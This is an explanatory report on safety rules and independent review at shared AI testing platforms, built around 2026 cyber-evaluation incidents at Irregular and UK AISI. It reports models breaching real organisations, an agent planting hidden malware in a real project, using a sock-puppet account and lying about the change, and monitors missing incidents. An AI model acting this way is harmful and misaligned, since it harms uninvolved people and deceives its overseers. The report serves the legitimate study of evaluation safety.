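# Independent review of safety rules and evaluations at shared AI testing platforms

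## What is a shared AI testing platform, and what is there to review?

AI developers test their models before release, often on computers, test sets or simulated environments that their competitors also use. These tests are called AI evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. Evaluators usually give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). Some evaluations measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others test for bad behaviour such as lying, or examine a company's safety procedures.

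A shared testing platform consists of computers, software, test sets or test environments that several AI developers use under one operator's terms. The operator is the company, consortium or public body that runs the platform. The members are the developers that use it, whether as paying customers, consortium members or grant holders. An outside challenger is anyone else who disputes a rule, a test or a result, such as an academic who thinks the scoring is wrong or a business whose website a model attacked during a test.

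Platforms come in several kinds, and they share quite different things:

- Commercial test environments. Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, simulates a company's network, gives a model an objective such as extracting data, and measures how far the model gets. Several leading developers buy this service. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a job usually involves at least thousands of simulations across two or more models, with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours.
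- Benchmark consortia. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. MLCommons' *Our Members* gives a count of more than 125 technology companies, academics and researchers who build benchmarks together. Membership brings influence over working groups, a part in reviewing benchmarks and the right to submit results, according to MLCommons' *Join Our Community*. Kanter (2026), in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, counted 24 organizations in the April round of one MLCommons benchmark, which measures how fast computer systems run trained models.
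- Public leaderboards. On LMArena, a website that ranks models from many developers, visitors compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them and vote for the better one.
- Joint exercises of government institutes. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe one such exercise on AI agents, which are models that use tools and act in steps. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led the work on cybersecurity. This kind stretches the definition a little, since it is the institutes that share the tools, and the developers' models are what they test.
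- Public computing programs. The National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States grants researchers time on computers that agencies and companies contribute. A program like this need not supply any test. It matters because an evaluation on its machines depends on its terms of use.

### Why developers share, and what it costs them

The most obvious reason to share a testing platform is to save money. An evaluation needs computing power, access to the model, test data, scoring tools, and the funding and agreements to keep them available. The operator of a shared platform can build a test environment, such as a simulated company, once and run it for every customer. Cheaper tests have the same appeal on a smaller scale. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organizations short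 of time, expertise or resources.

Developers and their customers also want scores that they can compare. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects agreement on methods between institutes to make evaluations more comparable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to hold scoring criteria and graders constant in every comparison. Prompts may have to differ if the purpose is to find out the most a model can do, because an evaluator learns little about a model from a prompt that suits it badly. Readers of the scores therefore need to know that two models can take the same test under different conditions.

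Expertise in AI testing is scarce. NPR quoted an estimate that there are a few dozen evaluation organizations in the world. Irregular, which has about 35 employees, is one of the few specialized suppliers of advanced security tests, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. Developers have large testing teams of their own but also see a use for outsiders. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading developers, gives three reasons for outside assessment: it can confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement expertise.

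When AI developers share a testing platform, one fault can affect all of them. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems in 2026 through what Irregular described as one underlying issue.

Scoring faults spread in the same way and may be harder to notice. If a shared grader is too lenient, every model's score rises and the ranking can still look normal. The government exercise on agents had a mild version of this problem, which testing more models with the same automated judges would not have fixed. Adan and colleagues point out that the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

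### Containment rules and assessment rules

Suppose an operator offers a cyber test in which a model must break into a simulated company and copy its customer database. The operator sets a network limit: the model's traffic may reach only addresses inside the simulation. It also sets a pass mark: the model gets 20 attempts, and it counts as below the danger line if it copies the database in no more than two of them. (In a test of dangerous skills, a low score is the good news.)

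The network limit is a containment rule, one that should stop the test from causing harm. Engineers usually enforce such rules with a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the model cannot affect other systems. The pass mark is an assessment rule. Assessment rules determine what a test covers, how the operator scores it, what counts as a pass, what the operator publishes and who may see the questions beforehand. In July 2026, NIST launched a program that tests models on data their developers have not seen (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

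The distinction matters because the two kinds of failure harm different people. A containment failure may harm people who didn't know the test was happening. A badly chosen pass mark misleads those who rely on the score, such as the developer's managers, its customers or a regulator.

One technical setting can serve both purposes, though. The International Network recommends that evaluators switch off internet access where a test does not need it, because a model could cheat by searching for the benchmark's answers online. Irregular argues for keeping some controlled access, because real attackers use the internet and a scenario without it is less realistic and may reveal less about the risk of misuse. In the example, opening the network raises the danger to outsiders and also changes what "two out of 20" means, because the model now has resources that it lacked before. An operator that revises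 its containment rule therefore changes the test, even if it keeps the same pass mark.

### The rule, the conduct and the result

A reviewer of this cyber test could examine whether a rule is good, whether the operator followed it, or what the result shows. These questions need separate answers because a problem with one doesn't imply a problem with the others.

Suppose the network limit is sensible, but an engineer leaves a route to the internet open. Someone who reads only the operator's rules will find nothing wrong. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reports a similar case. Anthropic's Claude model was supposed to have no internet access during its cybersecurity tests, but an error opened the connection in a handful of cases. After such a breach, however serious, the score is still valid if the logs show that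 none of the 20 attempts used the open route.

An operator might choose to open the network to make its test more realistic. Even if its staff follow this rule exactly and the score is a good guide to what an attacker could do with the model, the rule may still be wrong, because it exposes strangers to a risk they never accepted. Whether to open the network is still disputed. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that AI companies and security firms began to reconsider how they run tests after models from at least three firms escaped them.

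In the opposite case, the test is run correctly but people may still learn little from it, and tidy logs can make this hard to notice. For example, the network stays closed, the staff make no mistakes, and the model passes with exactly two successes in 20 attempts.

Chance is part of the problem. If the attempts are independent, two successes in 20 attempts give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 32%. A model with a true success rate of 25% would still score below the pass mark in about 9% of such tests. More attempts would reduce this uncertainty but cost more.

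Repeating a test does not help if it measures the wrong thing. Evaluators use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The simulated company might have no security staff watching for intruders, so success there would be weak evidence that a model could breach a well-defended target. External validity is whether the result carries over to conditions outside the test. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and the International Network warns that it may have done so even if it doesn't mention it. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. He also thought that some findings were strong evidence, so evaluations are still worth doing, but the conclusions drawn from them need to be checked separately from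 the paperwork.

### What makes a reviewer independent

Independent review is examination by people whom neither the operator nor the members can control. Independence is partly a matter of ownership and payment, but Adan and colleagues ask for more. They set three conditions for independent evaluation and treat all three as necessary.

One part of independence is freedom of judgment and publication. Evaluators must be able to choose their methods, interpret what they find and report it without undue influence from the developer. Adan and colleagues extend this requirement to influence from the organizations that supply the infrastructure. This extension is the important part for shared platforms, because a reviewer with no ties to any developer is still not independent if the platform's operator can block the report.

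Reviewers must also be able to run tests and repeat them, but they often have too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four, NPR reported. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. In the government exercises, an institute can be credited for a contribution without having the means to check the result. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the exercise on agents, and its staff are listed among the report's authors. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any models, though they acknowledge that the published reports may leave this out.

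The remaining condition is having the means to keep testing, because developers update their models and findings about older versions soon go out of date. AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages, ran on free computing credits from two providers. IrokoBench, another African-language benchmark, relied on five short-term sources of support. Both teams designed their own tests, but neither documented any computing access beyond the project, which it would need to test the next model. Adan and colleagues trace such gaps to a split between control over a test's design and control over the machines, data, funding and model access it depends on.

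This is a demanding standard, and Adan and colleagues concede that few academic evaluations would document all the minimum conditions in AEF-1. The three conditions are probably most useful for finding a reviewer's weak point, since very few reviewers would pass if they had to meet all three.

### Why a review of the developer leaves the platform unexamined

Most proposals for outside scrutiny focus on the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Suppose a developer claims that "our model succeeded in two of 20 attempts on the operator's cyber test". An auditor can verify this claim by confirming that the operator reported the figure and that the developer quoted it correctly, without checking whether the network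 was closed or whether the test was any good.

Better access to the developer does not solve this by itself. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. That access does not automatically extend to a supplier's servers, let alone to the tests the supplier ran there for Anthropic's competitors. The developer's own files on the supplier's tests may also be incomplete. After the 2026 failure, Irregular announced a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's setup, assumptions and parameters, to prevent future misunderstandings. An auditor who relied on a customer's understanding of the setup would have shared any misunderstanding in it.

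Rare faults add to the problem. Irregular said its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen records from one developer would have at most a 10% chance of finding an incident. Pooling all members' records would improve the odds, and the operator is the natural choice to do that because it ran the tests for all of them.

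A broad audit of a developer could still be useful. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organization, because checking one component in isolation can give a false picture of the overall risk. Such an auditor could ask how the developer chose its testing supplier, what the contract requires and whether anyone at the developer read the logs. But the audit would cover only one customer's view of the platform. Four such audits would produce four partial views, and none of the auditors would have the authority to make the operator change a rule. A review of the platform is limited too, since finding it in good order doesn't show whether a developer acts on a bad score.

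## What happened when four AI companies relied on one supplier's test environments?

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached real systems while being tested for hacking ability on Irregular's simulated networks. This happened because Irregular's environment had a working internet connection during tests that should have had none. A typical test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of information. Developers often switch off some of a model's safeguards for these tests to measure what it can do without them, so they depend on the test environment to keep the model away from other people's computers.

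### From the first test runs to the last disclosure

The earliest known case dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, although Anthropic did not find it until August. Anthropic's other cases began in April. Google's three breaches happened in May, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Constantin puts all the incidents in May, which conflicts with Anthropic's dates. OpenAI did not say in its statement when its test runs took place. CyberScoop dates OpenAI's incident to July 29, but OpenAI says that is the day Irregular notified it.

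Anthropic has given the most detailed account of the discovery. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own test environments and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic began searching its old transcripts (logs of what a model did and wrote during a test) on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had identified three incidents, and on July 27 it notified Irregular and the affected organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that neither it nor Irregular knew of the fault until Anthropic detected it.

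Other accounts give Irregular a larger role. Irregular wrote in its August 14 report that it had identified the problem in its own review and had taken steps to contain it after working with one customer. Globes' *המודלים השתוללו ואלופי הדיבייט מת"א תפסו כותרות ראשיות בעולם* describes an unusual sign in the test data during a busy period at Irregular. Nobody at Irregular or the developers could tell what it meant, and each developer spent days investigating its own part. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google about the hacks after learning of the Hugging Face breach.

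These accounts may all be partly true, since Anthropic could have found the fault in its own transcripts while Irregular found it in other customers' logs. But only Anthropic gives a date for each step, and Globes does not say who saw the unusual sign or when. Anthropic's claim to have been first is therefore better supported, though the company has an interest in being credited with finding the problem.

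Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29 and Google at the end of the month. It has since said that it told all the relevant developers in late July. The public heard from them one at a time:

- July 30: Anthropic published a long account of its three incidents.
- August 4: OpenAI (2026) reported one incident at Irregular, together with a separate one at UK AISI.
- August 5: Meta confirmed that its model had got into another company's systems. The sources differ by a day here. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a news report that dates the confirmation to Wednesday, August 5, and the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) uses the same date in a letter questioning Meta's safeguards. Fortune (2026) has the story breaking on Thursday.
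- September 18: Google confirmed, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies.

The disclosures differed a lot in detail. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". According to a source in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann, 2026), the model had also changed the company's internal systems.

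### How the containment rule failed

The rule was that a model under test should not be able to reach the internet. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, and OpenAI's models were told the same. The environment did have internet access, and no check caught the mismatch.

The companies have explained the mismatch in two ways. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular", which suggests that everyone agreed on the rule but somebody failed to apply it, a problem that calls for better engineering. Anthropic used that word too, but it also wrote of a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular. If so, the two companies may never have agreed on the rule, and Irregular's engineers may have set up the environment they thought the customer wanted. Preventing that would require a better agreement. A record of the network settings that both sides approved for each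 test would show which explanation is right, but none of the companies included one in its public account.

Anthropic named several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, watching the logs as the tests ran, and reading the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. It said that both companies had fallen short on these checks. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that keeping models off the internet during a test was a matter of "basic control measures".

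Under another Irregular rule, engineers normally check that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real company or website. In one scenario they missed a little-known domain with the same name, and several models targeted it. The check can fail even when done properly, because someone may register the domain later. The shared name would have done no harm if the internet connection had been closed.

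Irregular's best excuse is that the harmful steps were hard to spot in the logs. Ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model does in a hacking test, because hacking is the assignment, and the harmful steps usually came late, often after hundreds of turns. This explains why someone reading the model's actions could miss them. It is a less convincing explanation for missing the network traffic, because any connection to an outside address is a fault in a test that is supposed to be sealed off, whatever the model is doing.

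The fault at Irregular lasted for months, much longer than the incident at UK AISI. AISI had deliberately given models internet access, and some of them went beyond the limits of the test. AISI counted 19 such events, two of which involved an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation started, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

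AISI's case also casts some doubt on one of Anthropic's proposed remedies. Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. AISI's prompt identified the networks the models could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but it did not explain how the models could use the open internet, so a more complete prompt might still have helped.

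### What a search of 141,006 runs can establish

Anthropic first searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had got into outside systems. Four of the six affected the same organization, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

In August, Anthropic staff were assembling transcripts for METR, an independent AI evaluation organization that the company had asked to investigate, when they found a set that the first search had missed. These transcripts contained the January incident, which brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. In its September follow-up, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI agent for the first search, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

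Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others at least as severe.

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that it can detect incidents, and the four known incidents are a small test of that ability. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time, and one with a 70% chance would do so about 24% of the time. Anthropic's result is therefore evidence against a very poor search, but the search could still miss a fair number of incidents. The test was also easy, since Anthropic already knew about all four when it broadened the search.

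Using Claude as the reviewer adds another uncertainty. Anthropic tested new monitoring tools that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's wide search used a different method and did find the incident, but an AI reviewer could make the same kind of mistake elsewhere.

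A transcript is also weak evidence of what a model believed. In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (its disposition to act as its developers intend). In its reasoning, Claude had often called the real internet a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted this as what Claude believed. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims.

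By then, Anthropic had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model that had stopped its attack on its own in the original run continued it in most of the reruns.

Those reruns are also relevant to Google's case. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three of its incidents, which is good for the companies concerned. But a model that stopped once may have done so by chance, and Google's public statements do not mention any reruns.

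Constantin argues that one misconfigured environment reflects a problem with managing a supplier, whereas four developers losing control of their models would reflect what the models can do. It seems right to blame supplier management for the open connection, but the models differed in what they did with such a connection. Although Irregular wrote that its main incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time in Anthropic's simulated version of an exercise, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

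### One issue or several compromises?

In its August report, Irregular wrote that all the public disclosures referred to "the same underlying issue" and were "not materially separate incidents". It traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario and only one involved the shared company name. All the incidents involved an open internet connection, but Irregular's single scenario explains only some of them.

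A single cause can also affect many organizations. Leaving aside Anthropic's fourth incident, Anthropic reported that its models got into three organizations, OpenAI reported one, Meta one and Google three. These add up to eight, but models from different developers attacked the same domain, so the total includes some double counting and the number of distinct organizations could be anywhere from three to seven. Outsiders cannot work out the exact figure because the companies' statements do not name the organizations.

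The list of affected customers was also incomplete. On August 7, Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported asking Irregular whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only ones affected. A spokesperson said the investigation was ongoing and they could not go into details. They added that there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed incidents. If Irregular told Google in late July, as both companies now say, it already knew of a fourth customer when Martin asked.

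A week later, Irregular wrote that it had timed its report to follow "public comments from all relevant customers", but Google had not commented publicly on its case. Irregular also wrote in the report that it had given "some of the relevant parties" time to complete their disclosures, so by "all relevant customers" it may not have meant every affected customer. Still, most readers would have concluded that three customers were affected.

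Martin also objected to how Irregular described the attacks. Its spokesperson stressed that they did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action", while Anthropic had written that one of its models went to "extensive lengths". Both descriptions can be true, because a model can be very persistent with simple methods, but Irregular's makes the episode sound less serious.

There are reasons to limit disclosure. Customers may not want a supplier to reveal their involvement, and Globes reports that lawyers from all sides had to work out whether Irregular could share transcripts with the developers. Anthropic held back most of its own transcripts to protect the affected organizations. Google told the Guardian, whose report The Irish Times carried, that public disclosure was unnecessary because its model had not damaged the three companies. It also said it had made sure the companies knew, and a spokesperson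 told Bloomberg that Google had notified the authorities.

Private disclosure may be enough for the victims of a failure, but other developers learn from public disclosures. Anthropic found the fault at Irregular because OpenAI had publicly disclosed a different failure. If OpenAI had dealt privately with Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have searched its transcripts in July, and Irregular's other customers might have heard about the fault much later.

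The companies' obligations remained unsettled. Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer Martin's questions about possible legal action or contact with law enforcement. In October, after Anthropic reported a further set of less serious incidents, the Trump administration told AI companies to notify affected parties and fix the problems, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. A duty to notify affected parties would not have made Google's case public any sooner.

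### Irregular's explanation and its corrections

At an event in London on November 3, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the failure to human error and time pressure, Bloomberg reported. He said the "isolation guards" were not set up as intended for the specific tests. He called the fix "actually very straightforward" and said the company had made it the same day.

Lahav presumably meant the day of the discovery, because the incidents span at least January to May. If the repair was that easy, a routine check before each test would probably have been easy too. Time pressure plausibly contributed, given Irregular's usual turnaround of two or three days, but Irregular and its customers could change that. Bloomberg noted that Lahav had so far disclosed few technical details, which makes his explanation hard for outsiders to judge.

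Irregular disabled the affected evaluation soon after the discovery. By August 7 it had cut off internet access for all the models it tested, according to Semafor's source, and did not plan to restore it until it had a new containment process. In the August report it promised a number of longer-term corrections:

- much more manual review of what models do during tests, along with better tools for monitoring logs
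- an internal team whose job is to challenge the company's assumptions about security and containment
- a fresh check of fictional names before each run
- an agreed way of sharing transcripts after an incident, set up in advance
- a public white paper on how to run cyber evaluations safely.

Omer Nevo, Irregular's co-founder, said "We still have a lot to improve" in a Calcalist article of the same name.

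The corrections address the known faults. But Irregular did not promise in the report to let an outsider inspect its environment, so customers would have to trust that much of the improvement had been made. Some customers have started to set conditions. Anthropic now has requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. A column in SC Media proposes a contractual right to have past tests traced to a faulty configuration. It is unclear how much customers will demand, since Irregular says in Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* that it has lost no clients.

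### Would separate test environments have been safer?

The Hugging Face incident suggests that a developer can have just as serious a failure without sharing test environments. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in internal evaluations got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then reached Hugging Face's systems. The models at Irregular did not have to get around any such controls.

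The Irish Times' report also links Irregular to the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI placed the breach in its own internal evaluations and said on August 4 that the Irregular case was separate. OpenAI readily named Irregular as the source of the other fault, so it seems unlikely that it would have hidden the supplier's part in the breach.

A powerful model with reduced safeguards is therefore dangerous to outsiders whether it is tested in-house or in a supplier's environment. A developer that moves its tests in-house still needs working isolation and someone to monitor the network. The in-house failure was in one respect more alarming, because closing an open connection would not have prevented it.

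Sharing a supplier did create some risks of its own. Most obviously, one fault reached four developers. Also, because Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular set up the network, each could be wrong about what the other had done. This can happen between two teams in one company, but they can inspect each other's work more easily. The evidence was also split between companies. Anthropic could search 481 million of its own transcripts without learning anything about Gemini, and only Irregular could compare all four customers' tests.

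Sharing a supplier also made it easier to warn the companies once someone had found the fault. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27, and Irregular contacted OpenAI two days later. If four suppliers had each made a similar mistake, warning one of them would not have helped the other three find theirs.

### Who knew what, and when

The affected organizations depended almost entirely on others to tell them they had been breached. The two that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on July 30, so the public may have read about that breach before the victim knew about it. By September, Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected by its four incidents.

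| Date in 2026 | Operator (Irregular) | Members (the developers) | Affected organizations | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to July 22 | Unaware of the fault, according to Anthropic | Anthropic unaware, by its own account | The two that Anthropic later reached had noticed nothing | Unaware |
| July 23 to 27 | Hears from Anthropic on July 27, if it did not know already | Anthropic identifies three incidents | Anthropic reaches two of three | Unaware |
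| July 28 to 31 | Tells the other developers, by its own account | OpenAI hears on July 29 and Google at the end of the month; Meta hears in late July, by Irregular's account | Anthropic is still trying to reach the third | Learns of Anthropic's three incidents |
| August 4 to 14 | Knows about Google but does not name it | OpenAI and Meta disclose; Google does not | Irregular says that they know | Knows of three developers and one supplier |
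| Mid-August to September 17 | Continues its audit | Anthropic finds a fourth incident and discloses it in September | Anthropic says that it has told all those in its cases | Learns of Anthropic's fourth incident |
| September 18 | Confirms that all four developers' cases share one issue | Google confirms three breaches | Google says that its three know, without giving a date | Learns that Google was affected |
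| November 3 | Lahav blames human error and time pressure | No new disclosure about Irregular's tests | No new information | Has an explanation with few technical details |

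## How do evaluation platforms set and enforce safety rules?

The operator of a testing platform writes most of the platform's safety rules and usually checks its own compliance with them. UK AISI's July 2026 cyber evaluation is a useful example because AISI published a detailed account after some of the models targeted real people. AISI is a public body and Irregular is a commercial supplier, but both have to make the same decisions, from the initial agreement to the final report.

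### One evaluation from agreement to publication

An evaluation begins with an agreement on access to the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. It relies on voluntary agreements and loses access if a developer stops cooperating. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The minister confirmed that AISI is now testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

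According to an SC Media column, security teams normally write a commercial customer's contract to specify the targets, the systems that are off limits, the conditions for stopping and how long the tester keeps the evidence. These terms depend on the test environment working as both sides believe. If it doesn't, the customer may never find out, because most contracts require notice only when something goes wrong in that customer's own test. The column therefore proposes requiring operators to notify every customer whose runs used a faulty environment, even if the operator found the fault while testing someone else's model.

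The next step is to set the scope. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking tests, with an existing one. In a number of runs, a mistake in AISI's prompt made the task appear solvable only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI has since added checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. The mistake only partly explains why agents went beyond the scope, since some did so even when they had all the instructions they needed.

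AISI deliberately chose the two most important settings, giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous uses of a model. The developers allow AISI to disable these filters as a trusted testing partner. AISI also ran the agents in virtual machines that isolated them from its other systems. This containment rule held, and no agent tried to break out. The rule protected AISI's systems, but AISI put no comparable barrier between the agents and strangers on the internet.

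Someone then has to approve the settings as safe enough. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. AISI mentions no outside approval in its account. Internet access used to be the default for evaluations, but staff must now justify it.

The harmful activity took place between July 25 and 28. AISI had no dedicated monitoring of the evaluation as it ran, and the developers' filters were off. AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

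AISI could stop the test quickly because it controlled the machines. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, then ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI also decided for itself when to start again. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it was resuming most evaluations after pausing its riskiest cyber tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped with the new controls.

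The operator usually also writes the assessment rules that determine scores. Some schemes let others check the results. MLCommons, for instance, lets competing submitters object to each other's MLPerf results. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an independent evaluator review each set of scores and the evidence behind it before it joins a common pool. Under its proposed rules, a score is void if too much of the benchmark has leaked into the model's training data, and an agent's safety rating drops to zero if 20% or more of its actions are unsafe.

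The second penalty would probably miss behavior like that in AISI's test, because an agent that attacks someone in five of several hundred steps has an unsafe-action rate of 1% or 2%. Such a scoring rule is useful for comparing models, but it can't replace a containment rule.

The last step is the report, and AISI decided what to publish and when. Before publishing, it told GitHub, the software-sharing site where the worst activity occurred, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users involved. AISI also planned an independent review by METR but had not yet settled its scope. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published their own accounts. The first public accounts therefore came from the operator and two of the developers, all of which had reputations to protect.

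### Should a test use the real internet?

Like Irregular, AISI defends live internet access as realistic. It wanted to measure what models could do under conditions like those of a capable human attacker, and it says both of its settings are common practice in the field. A model that fails in a sealed test might succeed once it can download tools, look up known weaknesses and rent servers.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten affected runs in this case, out of 43 runs in all, or about one in five. That rate may not apply to other tests, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left account details and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

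iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes the worst sequence, in which an agent mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental keyword matches. The agent offered their project a change that looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained hidden malware. It then created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. When another user called the change malicious, the agent replaced the malware with a new version and publicly claimed to have fixed a mistake.

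The objection to such a test is that it puts at risk people who never agreed to take part and who gain little from it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. Two people helped keep AISI's test safe without knowing it. A maintainer refused the code, and another person, who suspected that it was malicious, opened it in an isolated environment.

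I would put the weight of the evidence against unrestricted access, though not against all access.

The agents needed the internet mainly to download tools, and an operator can allow downloads while blocking new accounts, uploads and messages. These limits would probably have stopped most of what Mythos 5 did on GitHub. They would also make the test less realistic, because real attackers deceive people.

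An operator can test for deception with simulated people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created AISI's evaluation in simulation and found that the model often attacked there too, even in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that the attack would harm real people. The simulation therefore revealed the dangerous behavior without exposing anyone to it. However, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, which makes its behavior harder to interpret. Live access does not remove this problem, because the model had reasoned the same way about real people in July.

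AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. That standard applies only to its own tests. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, so other operators can still choose a different standard.

### What an auditor can learn from a sample of runs

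If an operator lets an outside auditor read a random 2% of its run records, each affected run has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample. With k affected runs, the chance that the sample misses them all is 0.98^k, and the chance that it includes at least one is 1 − 0.98^k. The table compares these chances with those for a 10% sample.

| Affected runs | Chance that a 2% sample contains at least one | Chance that a 10% sample contains at least one |
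|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 6 | 11% | 47% |
| 35 | 51% | 97% |
| 200 | 98% | over 99.9% |

Anthropic found six runs in its first search. An auditor who read a 2% sample, about 2,800 transcripts, would have had an 11% chance of seeing at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read about 55,000.

In small evaluations, by contrast, a 2% sample can be too small to catch a problem even when it affects a high proportion of runs. Ten of AISI's 122 runs were affected, but a random 2% sample would have contained only about two records, with a 16% chance of including an affected run.

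These figures also assume that the auditor recognizes a bad run when reading it. An auditor who recognizes only half of bad runs has about a 6% chance of finding any of the six. An operator can avoid sampling by searching every transcript with software, and iTnews reports that AISI scanned about 40,000 old transcripts after its incident. Such a search can still miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search did.

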